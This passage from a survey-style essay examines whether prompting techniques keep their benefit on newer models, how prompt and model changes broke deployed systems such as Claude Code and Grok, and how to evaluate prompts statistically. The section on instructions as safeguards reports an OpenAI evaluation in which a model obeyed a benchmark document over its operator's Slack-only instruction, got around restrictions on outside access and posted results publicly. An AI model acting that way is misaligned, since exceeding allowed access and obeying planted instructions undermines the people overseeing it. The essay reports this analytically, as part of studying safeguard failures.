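The choice of papers and data creates further uncertainty. Salsabil and colleagues left out 19 papers whose tools need very large inputs, such as entire code repositories, and a single prompt would probably have performed poorly on such inputs. The $15 budget covered the full dataset for 15 papers, 10% to 70% of it for 16, and only 5% to 7% for the other four. Contamination could also have helped Sonnet 4.6, which won every comparison that used HumanEval. But HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the older models had probably trained on it too.

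### Running the old tools on newer models

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, provide the missing score for four tools that write unit tests (short programs that check other code). HITS divides each function into pieces and requests tests for each piece. SymPrompt lists the possible paths through a function and requests a test for each. TestSpark adds related code to the prompt. CoverUp finds the lines that the first tests missed and asks for more tests.

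The original papers mostly used GPT-3.5. Konstantinou and colleagues ran the tools on three later models, along with a plain prompt that simply asks for tests covering all the code. The test material was six complete Java projects with 3,657 functions. The table shows the share of lines of code that the working tests ran:

| Model | HITS | SymPrompt | TestSpark | CoverUp | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
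| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 41% | 24% | 39% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 29% | 25% | 37% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48% | 34% | 25% | 42% | 60% |

The plain prompt had the highest total on all three models. When Konstantinou and colleagues planted small faults in the code, the plain prompt's tests also detected the most. On this evidence, the tools are no longer worth using for an average project.

The results for individual projects are less one-sided. With GPT-4o-mini, the plain prompt covered the most lines in only three of the six projects. In one of the other three, it covered 50% and CoverUp covered 84%. In one project where the plain prompt led, it covered 46% and none of the four tools covered more than 16%. A gap that large might come from a technical problem running the tools on that project, since all four ran inside the same framework.

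When tests from the plain prompt failed, the program sent the error messages back to the model for correction, up to five times. This repair loop was once a new technique, and an early system called ChatTester used it to produce more tests that compiled and passed. The experiment therefore suggests that the additions to the loop are no longer useful, but it doesn't test the loop. Konstantinou and colleagues also didn't run the plain prompt on GPT-3.5, so the four tools may never have outperformed the plain prompt.

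### All four scores

Running a prompting technique and a baseline prompt on both an older and a newer model can show whether the technique's gain has shrunk. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) made this comparison for four techniques and three pairs of models. The models wrote Python functions from real projects, and a function counted as correct if it passed the project's tests.

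The first technique was few-shot prompting with two examples, and the second was a request to reason step by step. The third, contrastive chain-of-thought, added worked examples of correct and incorrect reasoning to that request. The fourth, adapted from "program of thought", was a request to express the reasoning as code. The table shows how many more or fewer of the 195 tasks each model solved with each technique than with a plain prompt, averaged over three runs. The older model of each pair comes first.

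| Model | Few-shot | Step by step | Contrastive | Reasoning as code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

On all three newer models, the two techniques that provide examples improved performance, while the two that only ask for a style of reasoning slightly reduced it. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the usefulness of techniques changes differently over time in each model family. They say the GPT models need less help over time, while the Qwen models "continue to benefit". The claim about Qwen doesn't fit the older Qwen model, which did worse with examples than without them.

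Most of these differences are small, and Rudyk and colleagues did no significance tests. Repeating the runs three times doesn't help much, because the models gave similar results each time and the 195 tasks stayed the same. The two Mistral models also differ greatly in size, with 7 billion and about 123 billion parameters.

The few-shot result for GPT-4o shows how fragile comparisons between model generations are. Rudyk and colleagues measured a gain of 1.3 percentage points with GPT-4o, down from 4.3 with GPT-3.5. Khojah and colleagues, whose experiment they were partly repeating, had found a gain of 3.9 points with GPT-4o on the same 195 tasks. If that figure is right, few-shot prompting lost little of its benefit on the newer model. The two GPT-4o results differ by 2.6 points, almost as much as the 3.0-point drop between generations.

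### Gains that may never have existed

A technique can also fail on a newer model because the original result was wrong or depended on unusual conditions. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (June 2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff retested several well-known techniques on six models, most of them new at the time. They had found many faulty questions in the five reasoning benchmarks they used, so they checked 150 questions from each by hand.

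Adding "Let's think step by step" had no effect on average, although the paper that introduced the phrase in 2022 reported an average improvement of about 36%. Telling the model that it was an expert and making emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career" each added about 1 point, but neither gain was statistically significant. Repeating the question helped the two Llama 3 models significantly but none of the others.

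The result for step-by-step reasoning seems to contradict the large gains in maths that Sprague and colleagues found. Different baselines probably explain much of the difference. Sprague and colleagues' baseline prompt asked for the answer directly, whereas the plain prompt here let the model write at any length before its final answer. GPT-4o's responses to the plain prompt already averaged 531 characters, and a request for reasoning can't add much if the model reasons anyway. But Vaugrante and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 often gave short answers to the plain prompt and didn't benefit from step-by-step prompting either.

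The emotional appeals are a better example of a gain that was doubtful from the start. The original paper claimed a relative improvement of 115%. Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the effect from its published figures, averaging over all the appeals instead of picking the best one, and found an improvement of 4.4% on the main group of tasks. That effect is small enough to explain why it failed to reappear, even without better models.

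### Repeated trials and pass thresholds

A research group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School has tested popular prompting advice in a series of short reports. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per prompt. They applied three separate rules for passing a question, which required correct answers in all 100 trials, at least 90, or at least 51. The strictest rule suits tasks where no error is acceptable, and the loosest suits systems that ask the same question several times and take the majority answer.

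The threshold can decide whether a prompt appears to help. One of their tests removed an instruction telling the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is...". The table shows how many percentage points the instruction added to the share of questions passed:

| Correct trials needed to pass | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | +8.6 | +12.1 |
| At least 90 | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| At least 51 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

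The instruction made the models more consistent without significantly changing how many questions they usually got right. Part of this effect could come from scoring. If a scoring program occasionally failed to find the answer in a free-form reply, those failures would lower the strict score much more than the majority score.

Meincke and colleagues also report that neither model did significantly better than random guessing under the strictest rule, which requires 100 correct answers in a row on the same question. This is misleading because they compared the models with a fixed baseline of 25%, the expected score for guessing once among four options. Random guessing would almost never meet the strictest rule, so the proper baseline is close to zero.

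The politeness test compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". Over the whole benchmark, the difference was not significant for GPT-4o at any threshold. On individual questions, the difference in success rate reached 61 percentage points in favor of "please" and 63 in favor of the order. These are the most extreme of 198 questions, but with 100 trials per prompt, chance can't plausibly explain differences of that size. As in the rewording experiments, the average stayed stable while results on particular questions changed greatly, and there was no evident way to predict which questions would benefit from politeness.

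In the fourth report, *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested personas on six models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini. They asked each question 25 times per persona, using GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro. They note that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all suggest prompts such as "You are a world-class Python developer" in their guides.

No expert persona reliably improved accuracy on GPQA for any model, even when the expertise matched the subject. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved modestly with all five expert personas, by as much as 8.9 points. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain, though it did gain 9.8 points on GPQA when prompted to act as a young child. With so many combinations of persona, model and benchmark, a few odd results like this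 are to be expected.

Toddler and layperson personas often lowered accuracy. When prompted to act as an expert in an unrelated subject, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in more than 10 of the 25 trials on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge. Basil and colleagues add that personas may still be useful for setting the tone of an answer, which these benchmarks don't measure.

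### A simple technique that worked on every model

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) found that giving a model the whole prompt twice often improved its accuracy. They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on ten benchmark configurations, telling them to answer without reasoning. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 combinations of model and configuration, and never significantly lowered it.

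A plausible explanation for why repeating the prompt helps is that most language models process text in one direction, so the computation for each word can draw only on the words before it. If a prompt lists four answer options and then asks the question, the model processes the options before the question. In the second copy, every word comes after a complete version of the prompt. Leviathan and colleagues also padded prompts with full stops to the same length as the repeated prompts. This didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come from length alone.

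The 47 wins partly reflect the choice of tests. Of the 70 combinations, 21 placed the answer options before the question, where repetition should help most. Another 14 used two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the benefit of repetition. In one, which asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. The gains were smaller for ordinary multiple-choice questions with the question first. Leviathan and colleagues also used a lenient significance test, which could produce about three or four wins by chance, far fewer than 47.

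The advantage mostly disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked the same models to think step by step. Repetition then helped in five of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the other 22. They explain that written reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the model has already repeated it. This may also be why repeating the question helped so few models in Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, where the models were free to reason. The effect on current reasoning models could differ, because Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2025, and asking a model to think step by step isn't quite the same as using one trained to reason.

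### Whether stronger models make techniques unnecessary

Gains from prompting techniques do not always shrink as models improve. The gain from contrastive examples grew from the older to the newer model in all three of Rudyk and colleagues' pairs. Prompt optimization also raised accuracy on held-out maths problems by more than 5 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is much newer than any model in their study. Step-by-step requests, however, failed on all three of their newer models, possibly because the technique compensates for a weakness that those models no longer have.

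Salsabil and colleagues instead favour the view that techniques that patch a weakness soon become obsolete, while those that give the model new information last. There is a good argument for this, because even a very capable model has no information about how the parts of a company's private software depend on each other unless something supplies it. A better model might even make more use of that information. Consistent with this view, the tools that supplied project facts or specialised procedures compared best with the single prompt.

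But the design made that outcome likely, because the single prompt couldn't look anything up. Its losses show that the information is valuable, but they don't show that the published tool is still the best way to provide it. Salsabil and colleagues expect that a simple feedback loop or access to tools would close much of the gap. CoverUp's result also fits poorly with their view, because CoverUp tells the model exactly which lines its tests have missed and still had lower total coverage than the plain prompt.

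Neither reading easily explains prompt repetition. It adds no information and only compensates for a weakness, yet it helped every model that Leviathan and colleagues tested. The weakness comes from the order in which the models process text, so a model can learn much more and still have it. Written reasoning can get around the weakness, and repetition is then no longer needed.

A prompting technique's benefit may depend on whether the model can get what the technique provides in another way, such as from training, by reasoning or with a tool. This distinction fits more of the evidence and would explain why asking for steps does little for a model that already writes them, while a list of project dependencies still helps a model that can't inspect the project. It remains tentative, because none of these studies follows a technique through more than two generations of models, and Salsabil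 and colleagues' categories contain between three and nine tools each.

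## Observations of prompts in deployed systems

Developers of live products often do not choose the questions or know which model is answering, unlike researchers who rerun a technique on a newer model. Users phrase requests in their own way, hold long conversations and paste in unexpected material, and the model may also search the web or run programs. Evidence from real use can cover all these conditions at once.

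Evidence from deployed systems usually lacks a control condition, so we can't tell what the same users would have got from a different prompt. Outsiders also don't know how often the prompt ran without trouble. Companies decide what to disclose, and very little is public. Most of it consists of their own accounts of failures that users had already noticed, since a company has little reason to write about an edit that worked or one that did slight harm without complaints.

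### Prompt edits with unexpected effects

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change to the system prompt of Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. The model Opus 4.7 tended to produce long answers, so Anthropic added a line limiting text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the change on 16 April. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the word limits for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

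Users' complaints led to this discovery partly by luck, because Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, about six weeks before it released the new line. It also traced the trouble to two other changes. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

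The public evidence against the prompt line is thin. Anthropic doesn't say what the evaluation measured, how large it was or how many other evaluations it ran. If it ran many, a 3% drop may have appeared in one by chance, though this is less likely because both models got worse. Anthropic also says that the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it might be harmless in a different prompt.

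Complaints are an even less reliable warning when nobody reads the output. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user who said that people working directly with the tool notice and correct a drop in quality, but that in an automated pipeline the drop can stay hidden until several tasks later.

The other well-known cases involve Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked about it. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, someone had made an unauthorised edit to the prompt on 14 May that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the edit bypassed xAI's review process, so the episode provides little evidence about what testing can catch.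 The failure came to light through Grok's public replies. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for problems that its automated systems miss.

The second incident is more informative about prompts. On the night of 7 July 2025, a code update added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, and they stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok posted hateful replies, and xAI switched it off on X. xAI then experimented with removing instructions and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said the instruction about tone made Grok go along with hateful posts in the same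 thread.

That instruction would probably do no harm in replies to friendly posts, so a test on ordinary posts could easily have missed the problem. xAI said it normally tests the system prompt on a range of X users before a release. But the extra lines came from the code that assembles the prompt, so a test of the intended prompt would not have included them. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked whether tests before Grok's updates of 14 May and 4 July had shown signs of antisemitism, which suggests that xAI had made little information about its testing public.

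Outsiders also can't confirm that these three lines were the cause. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's main system prompt during the same days to tell it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. PolitiFact adds that Musk had announced a significantly improved Grok on 4 July. xAI could test the changes separately, but it published only its conclusions.

The *New York Times* came closer to a controlled test by asking Grok the same questions after different updates. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the political right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A single instruction can therefore affect topics quite differently, although other changes to Grok may have contributed to the shift.

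Web search caused another problem. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for it, the model searched the web and sometimes found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", according to an xAI statement that Willison quotes. A test set written before the meme spread could not have included it. Grok 4 also searched for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. xAI edited the prompt to reduce both problems. It treated the edit for the second problem as a stopgap, and The Decoder (2025) quotes a note in the system prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

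### Instructions as safeguards

Developers also use instructions to forbid actions, and these prohibitions can fail in situations that tests don't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got around restrictions designed to block outside access, and posted its results publicly.

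This incident shows that compliance in ordinary tests did not guarantee compliance when a document in the task contained a conflicting instruction. It doesn't show how often this happens, because OpenAI doesn't report how many runs had a similar conflict or how many of those ended well.

The Slack instruction may never have been the effective safeguard. Earlier models gave up on the GitHub step because they couldn't find a way past the restrictions, so it was the technical barrier that kept the results private. An evaluator who looked only at where the results ended up would have credited the instruction instead.

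OpenAI says its existing evaluations had missed the new failures and its models were worse at retaining instructions during long runs. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions better and added a monitor that can stop a session. It then restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, but doesn't say how many runs that covers.

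### Model updates that break prompts

A prompt can also stop working when nobody has edited it, because the model behind it has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave an early demonstration. They ran the same prompts on the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In two maths tasks, they compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a plain one. In the first, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and in the second it had to count "happy numbers", which are defined by repeatedly adding the squares of a number's digits. The table shows the gain from chain-of-thought in percentage points:

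| Task and model | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers, GPT-4 | +24.4 | +0.1 |
| Prime numbers, GPT-3.5 | −0.9 | +15.8 |
| Happy numbers, GPT-4 | +56.6 | +3.2 |
| Happy numbers, GPT-3.5 | −1.6 | +20.6 |

In three months, chain-of-thought prompting went from very useful to nearly useless on GPT-4, while the opposite happened on GPT-3.5. The June version of GPT-4 had largely stopped writing out steps, and its average answer to the prime-number question shrank from 638 characters to four.

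In their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found evidence in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" (Chen et al., 2023) that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but none that the model had become less capable. Many readers had taken the paper as proof of a decline. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability. They pointed out that the test of identifying primes in the paper's first version included only prime numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a change in guessing looked like a collapse in ability.

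The current version of the paper includes 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy with chain-of-thought still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as the March version. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound, so the model may have done more than apply this rule, but its score doesn't prove that it did.

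The programming results have a clearer explanation. On 50 problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June version scored 70% and the March version still scored 52%. GPT-4 had improved at these problems, but software that ran its answers directly would still have broken because the model no longer followed the instruction to write only code.

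Developers have reported similar problems with later models. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, the authors' company's search product, which turns plain questions into database queries. Its old prompts passed all the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 often left out steps that a question only implied, such as sorting by date when a user asked about a trend "over time". The company couldn't keep using GPT-4-32k because OpenAI was shutting it down.

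Rewritten prompts with more explicit rules passed every test on GPT-4.1. But Tripathi and colleagues recommend revising prompts until all the tests pass, so a 100% score doesn't show how the prompts would do on new questions. They acknowledge that such tests protect only the existing workload, and they have since built a set of 110 questions based on customers' use.

Prompts may be especially fragile where they rely on a model's default behaviour. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a controlled experiment. The researchers collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including a requirement to warn travellers about the weather, and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task. Across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases after an update. Drops of more than 20% affected 5.9%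 of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one minor update, for example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

Developers can easily overlook these unstated requirements because models often meet them anyway. When Yang and colleagues left out requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, models still met 65.2% of them. A developer might delete such a line as redundant and learn that it was needed only after the next update. But stating every requirement isn't a good solution either, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as prompts became longer.

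Even an update that raises the average score can make some previously correct answers wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* calls these cases negative flips.

The main finding of that 2026 paper, stated in its title, means a developer can't rely on one warning sign to identify the affected answers and has to test them.

Some apparent changes may not come from an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which Claude Sonnet 4 was asked for the same database function on two consecutive days. The first day's code passed every check, but the second day's failed a security check. The paper suggests a silent change to the infrastructure, but a model can also write different code each time it receives the same prompt. Repeating the request several times on both days would have helped separate the two explanations.

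### Whether machine-written paraphrases resemble real wording

Experiments on wording often use paraphrases written by a language model, as Faghih and colleagues did. Researchers can't easily check whether these paraphrases resemble what people type, because companies have good reasons to keep users' messages private.

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, argue that when a model paraphrases freely, its paraphrases are distributed differently from real users' wording. This is plausible, but they had no large collection of user messages to test it. They instead had models make five kinds of change using rules from linguistic research: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. This gives more control over the paraphrases but doesn't show how often users write each way.

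They tested nine fairly small open models on MMLU and on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. On average, the rule-based and free paraphrases had similarly small effects, changing accuracy by less than 4% in relative terms. Individual kinds of paraphrase sometimes had larger effects that cancelled out. On BBQ, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by 1.9% with formal wording and fell by 1.6% with synonyms, while the average over all five kinds was almost unchanged. Someone who always writes in one style could therefore get consistently better or worse answers than the average suggests.

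The most dramatic result is less convincing. Switching between active and passive voice lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on abstract algebra by nearly 12%, but the automatic quality filter handled this kind of paraphrase worst. When Chataigner and colleagues compared the filter with human judgments on part of BBQ, only 43% of the voice changes it accepted were valid. Some of the algebra questions may therefore have changed in meaning.

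Real messages also differ from benchmark questions in ways that paraphrasing doesn't reproduce. Users leave out facts, ask for two things at once and refer to things they wrote earlier in the conversation, whereas a good paraphrase of an exam question still contains everything needed to answer it. Tests with machine-written paraphrases can show that a model is sensitive to wording, but without access to real messages, researchers can't tell whether the problem is larger or smaller for users than in those tests.

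## What a fuller evaluation requires

Developers can learn far more than they would from a single benchmark score if they decide in advance what they want to claim, even though they seldom have real inputs to test on before a launch and no test can cover every later use. Suppose a software company has an optimized prompt that sorts support emails by urgency. "The prompt works" is too vague to test. A better claim is that the prompt sorts emails more accurately than a plain instruction does, and that this advantage will hold when customers write about new products. This claim specifies both a baseline and a change in the emails, so the company knows what data it needs.

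The company should write down its claim before it sees any results. If it tests whether the gain survives ten kinds of change and picks its claim afterwards, it can easily find a kind that the gain survived by luck.

### A baseline with equal tuning

An evaluation should compare a new prompting method with a plain prompt and put the same effort into tuning both. Suppose the two methods are equally accurate on average, and accuracy varies across wordings of each prompt with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a team tries 20 wordings of the new prompt and keeps the best, it can expect that wording to score about 5.6 points above average. A baseline with only one wording will tend to score about average, so the team will report a large gain for a method that has no advantage.

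Equal tuning means giving both prompts the same examples, the same number of attempts, and equally clear instructions about the answer format. If the format instructions differ, the new prompt may score higher just because the scorer can parse its answers.

### How many wordings to test

A score has at least two sources of error, the choice of questions and the choice of wording. Suppose *N* calls each use a different question, and the team divides them equally among *K* wordings. The standard error of the average accuracy is then roughly

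√[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *N* + *s*² / *K* ]

where *p* is the accuracy and *s* is the standard deviation between wordings. With an accuracy of 70% and wordings that differ by 3 points, the errors in percentage points are:

| Wordings | Questions | Error from questions | Error from wordings | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 3.00 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.46 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.87 | 1.7 |
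| 100 | 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

Spreading the original 1,000 calls over 12 wordings halves the error, while using ten times as many questions with one wording barely reduces it.

The 3 points are an assumption, and the right number of wordings depends on the real figure. When Hua and colleagues scored Gemma-2 with a judge, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by only half a point between templates, so one template would have been nearly enough. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for estimating how many wordings an evaluation needs. The method treats a model's score as varying across all prompts with the same meaning, and uses a random sample of those prompts to estimate the score's moments, such as its mean and variance.

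The number of runs needed varies by test. To reduce the standard error from wordings to *e* points, a test needs about (*s*/*e*)² of them, where *s* is the standard deviation of scores across wordings. For an error of 1 point, that is 9 wordings if *s* is 3 and 36 if *s* is 6. A team can start with a small batch, estimate *s* and then work out how many more it needs.

An average doesn't show how low the score can fall with an unlucky wording. If 1,000 questions are split evenly among 12 wordings, each wording gets only about 83, so its score has a standard error of about 5 points. PromptEval, introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), addresses this by estimating the full distribution of scores over a given pool of templates.

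Imagine a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. PromptEval runs a small share of the cells, chosen so that every template and every question gets about the same number of runs. It then fits a statistical model to the results. In the simplest version, the probability that template *i* leads to a correct answer on question *j* is

σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

where θᵢ is the quality of the template, βⱼ is the difficulty of the question, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. PromptEval uses this model to predict the cells it hasn't run, averages each row and sorts the averages. The median then describes a typical template, and the 5th percentile describes a poor one, such as an inexperienced user might write.

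An MMLU subject has about 250 questions on average, so 100 templates give about 25,000 template-question pairs. Versions of PromptEval that also use information about each template's text could usually estimate the median score accurately from 200 pairs, or two questions per template. Estimates for the best and worst templates needed more pairs. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated that measuring the whole spread of scores takes the equivalent of two to four ordinary runs with a single template.

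PromptEval's estimates apply only to the templates in its pool, and Maia Polo and colleagues say how to choose that pool is an open question. If the scorer misreads answers under some templates, the estimated spread will include those errors. The simplest version assumes that a good template helps on every question, although a template can correct some answers and spoil others. This simplification affects predictions about individual questions more than a template's average score.

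Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Scores for the whole benchmark varied relatively little, but within a subject, most models scored around 10 points higher with their best template than with their worst. No group of templates consistently suited all the models, so evaluators can't avoid the problem by agreeing on one good template.

A team can also ask half the questions in two wordings each, which takes no more calls than asking every question once. This shows how often a change of wording changes the result, which can't be measured with only one wording per question. But the average score is usually less precise than if every call used a different question, because two answers to the same question tend to agree.

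### New topics and another source

If the company splits its emails at random, messages about the same fault will be in both the tuning data and the test data. The optimizer can then write a rule about that fault that raises the test score. To prevent this, the company should put all the emails about a fault in the same set, much as Lumer and colleagues did with questions from the same article. It should also not use the test emails until the prompt is finished.

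Emails on new topics from the same inbox still share its quirks, so the company also needs a second set from another source, perhaps a firm it has just bought. It should run several wordings of each prompt on this set.

The company should repeat the comparison on its current model, the likely replacement and a model from another vendor. It should first change only the model or only the data, because if it changes both and the gain disappears, it won't know which change was responsible.

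An optimizer's result also depends on random choices during the search, so one successful run doesn't show that the optimizer usually works. Lumer and colleagues' first run produced a prompt with a gain of 0.079 on unseen topics and a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107. That interval describes only this prompt, which is what a company needs if it has already chosen the prompt. A researcher recommending the optimizer to others needs an interval for the optimizer itself. If we treat the gains from all three runs as a sample of what the optimizer can do, the average is 0.107 and the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.17.

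### Checking the scorer

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out that when a language model judges the answers, its bias is unknown and hard to estimate without correct labels. People therefore need to mark some of the answers.

A judge's bias cancels out of the difference between two prompts' scores only if it affects both equally, which it may not. Suppose each prompt gets 30% of questions wrong, and the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers when they are short and 10% when they come with a long explanation. A prompt that asks for explanations then gains 1.5 points over one that asks for short answers from the judge's mistakes alone. To detect this, people should mark a random sample of answers from each prompt without knowing which prompt produced them.

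The judge's own prompt and random seed matter too. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 versions of its judging instructions and had it assess four models of similar ability. The ranking of the four changed under 36% of the versions. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) varied only the judge's random seed and recommends accounting for the resulting variation when the stakes are high. An evaluator can do so by running the judge several times, but only the human marks will reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

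### Reporting the difference

Suppose both prompts answer the same 1,000 questions, and accuracy rises from 70% with the plain prompt to 75% with the new one. The new prompt corrects 110 wrong answers and makes 60 correct ones wrong. If *b* is the number of gains, *c* the number of losses and *n* the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

√[ *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n* ] / *n*

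which is 1.3 points here. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 2.5 to 7.5 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the scores as unrelated would get a wider interval, from 1.1 to 8.9. The counts are worth reporting as well, because the 60 new mistakes could matter more to customers than the 110 corrections.

This interval applies to one wording of each prompt. In the invented example at the beginning, the gains under three wordings were 6, −1 and 1 points. The average gain is 2 points, but with only three results that vary this much, the interval is about 9 points either way. With the same amount of variation, the team would need about 15 wordings to narrow the interval to 2 points either way.

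It also takes more data to show that a gain has shrunk than to show that it exists. If the gain is 5 points on the original emails and 2 points on those from the other firm, and each figure has a standard error of 1.3, the fall of 3 points has a standard error of 1.8. A fall of that size could easily be due to chance. But the data are also consistent with a much larger fall, so the company shouldn't conclude that the gain has survived.

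These calculations assume that every question provides separate evidence. Suppose the 1,000 emails concern 100 faults, with ten emails about each. If the model misunderstands a fault, it may get all ten wrong. With a correlation of 0.2 between results for the same fault, the variance of the average accuracy is larger by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The 1,000 emails then provide about as much information as 357 independent ones, and the standard error for an accuracy of 70% rises from 1.45 points to 2.4. A confidence interval calculated as if all 1,000 were independent would be about 40% too narrow.

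Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found signs of such relationships in four benchmarks. They recorded which models succeeded on each question and found that these patterns were more alike across questions than they would be if each model's successes fell on random questions. One benchmark, ANLI, includes people's explanations of why a model failed on a question, for example because it didn't add up some losses. Questions with similar explanations tended to have similar patterns of success, which suggests that a single weakness can cause several failures.

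The study doesn't show how much wider the intervals should be. Some questions are harder for every model, which would also make the patterns alike but wouldn't make the intervals too narrow if the questions were drawn independently. Ailem and colleagues also gave the questions random weights 100,000 times, and a model's accuracy changed by up to 10%. The same procedure would produce a range of about 12 points with 1,200 independent questions and a score near 60%, so this result is not evidence that the questions are related.

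An evaluator who knows which items belong together can correct for this by resampling whole groups. The company would draw 100 faults at random from its list, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gain using all the emails about those faults. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

An evaluation should also report how much it cost to find the prompt and how much it costs to use it. A prompt that makes every answer four times as long should be compared with other ways of spending the same money, such as using the plain prompt on a stronger model.

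### Partial adoption in two benchmarks

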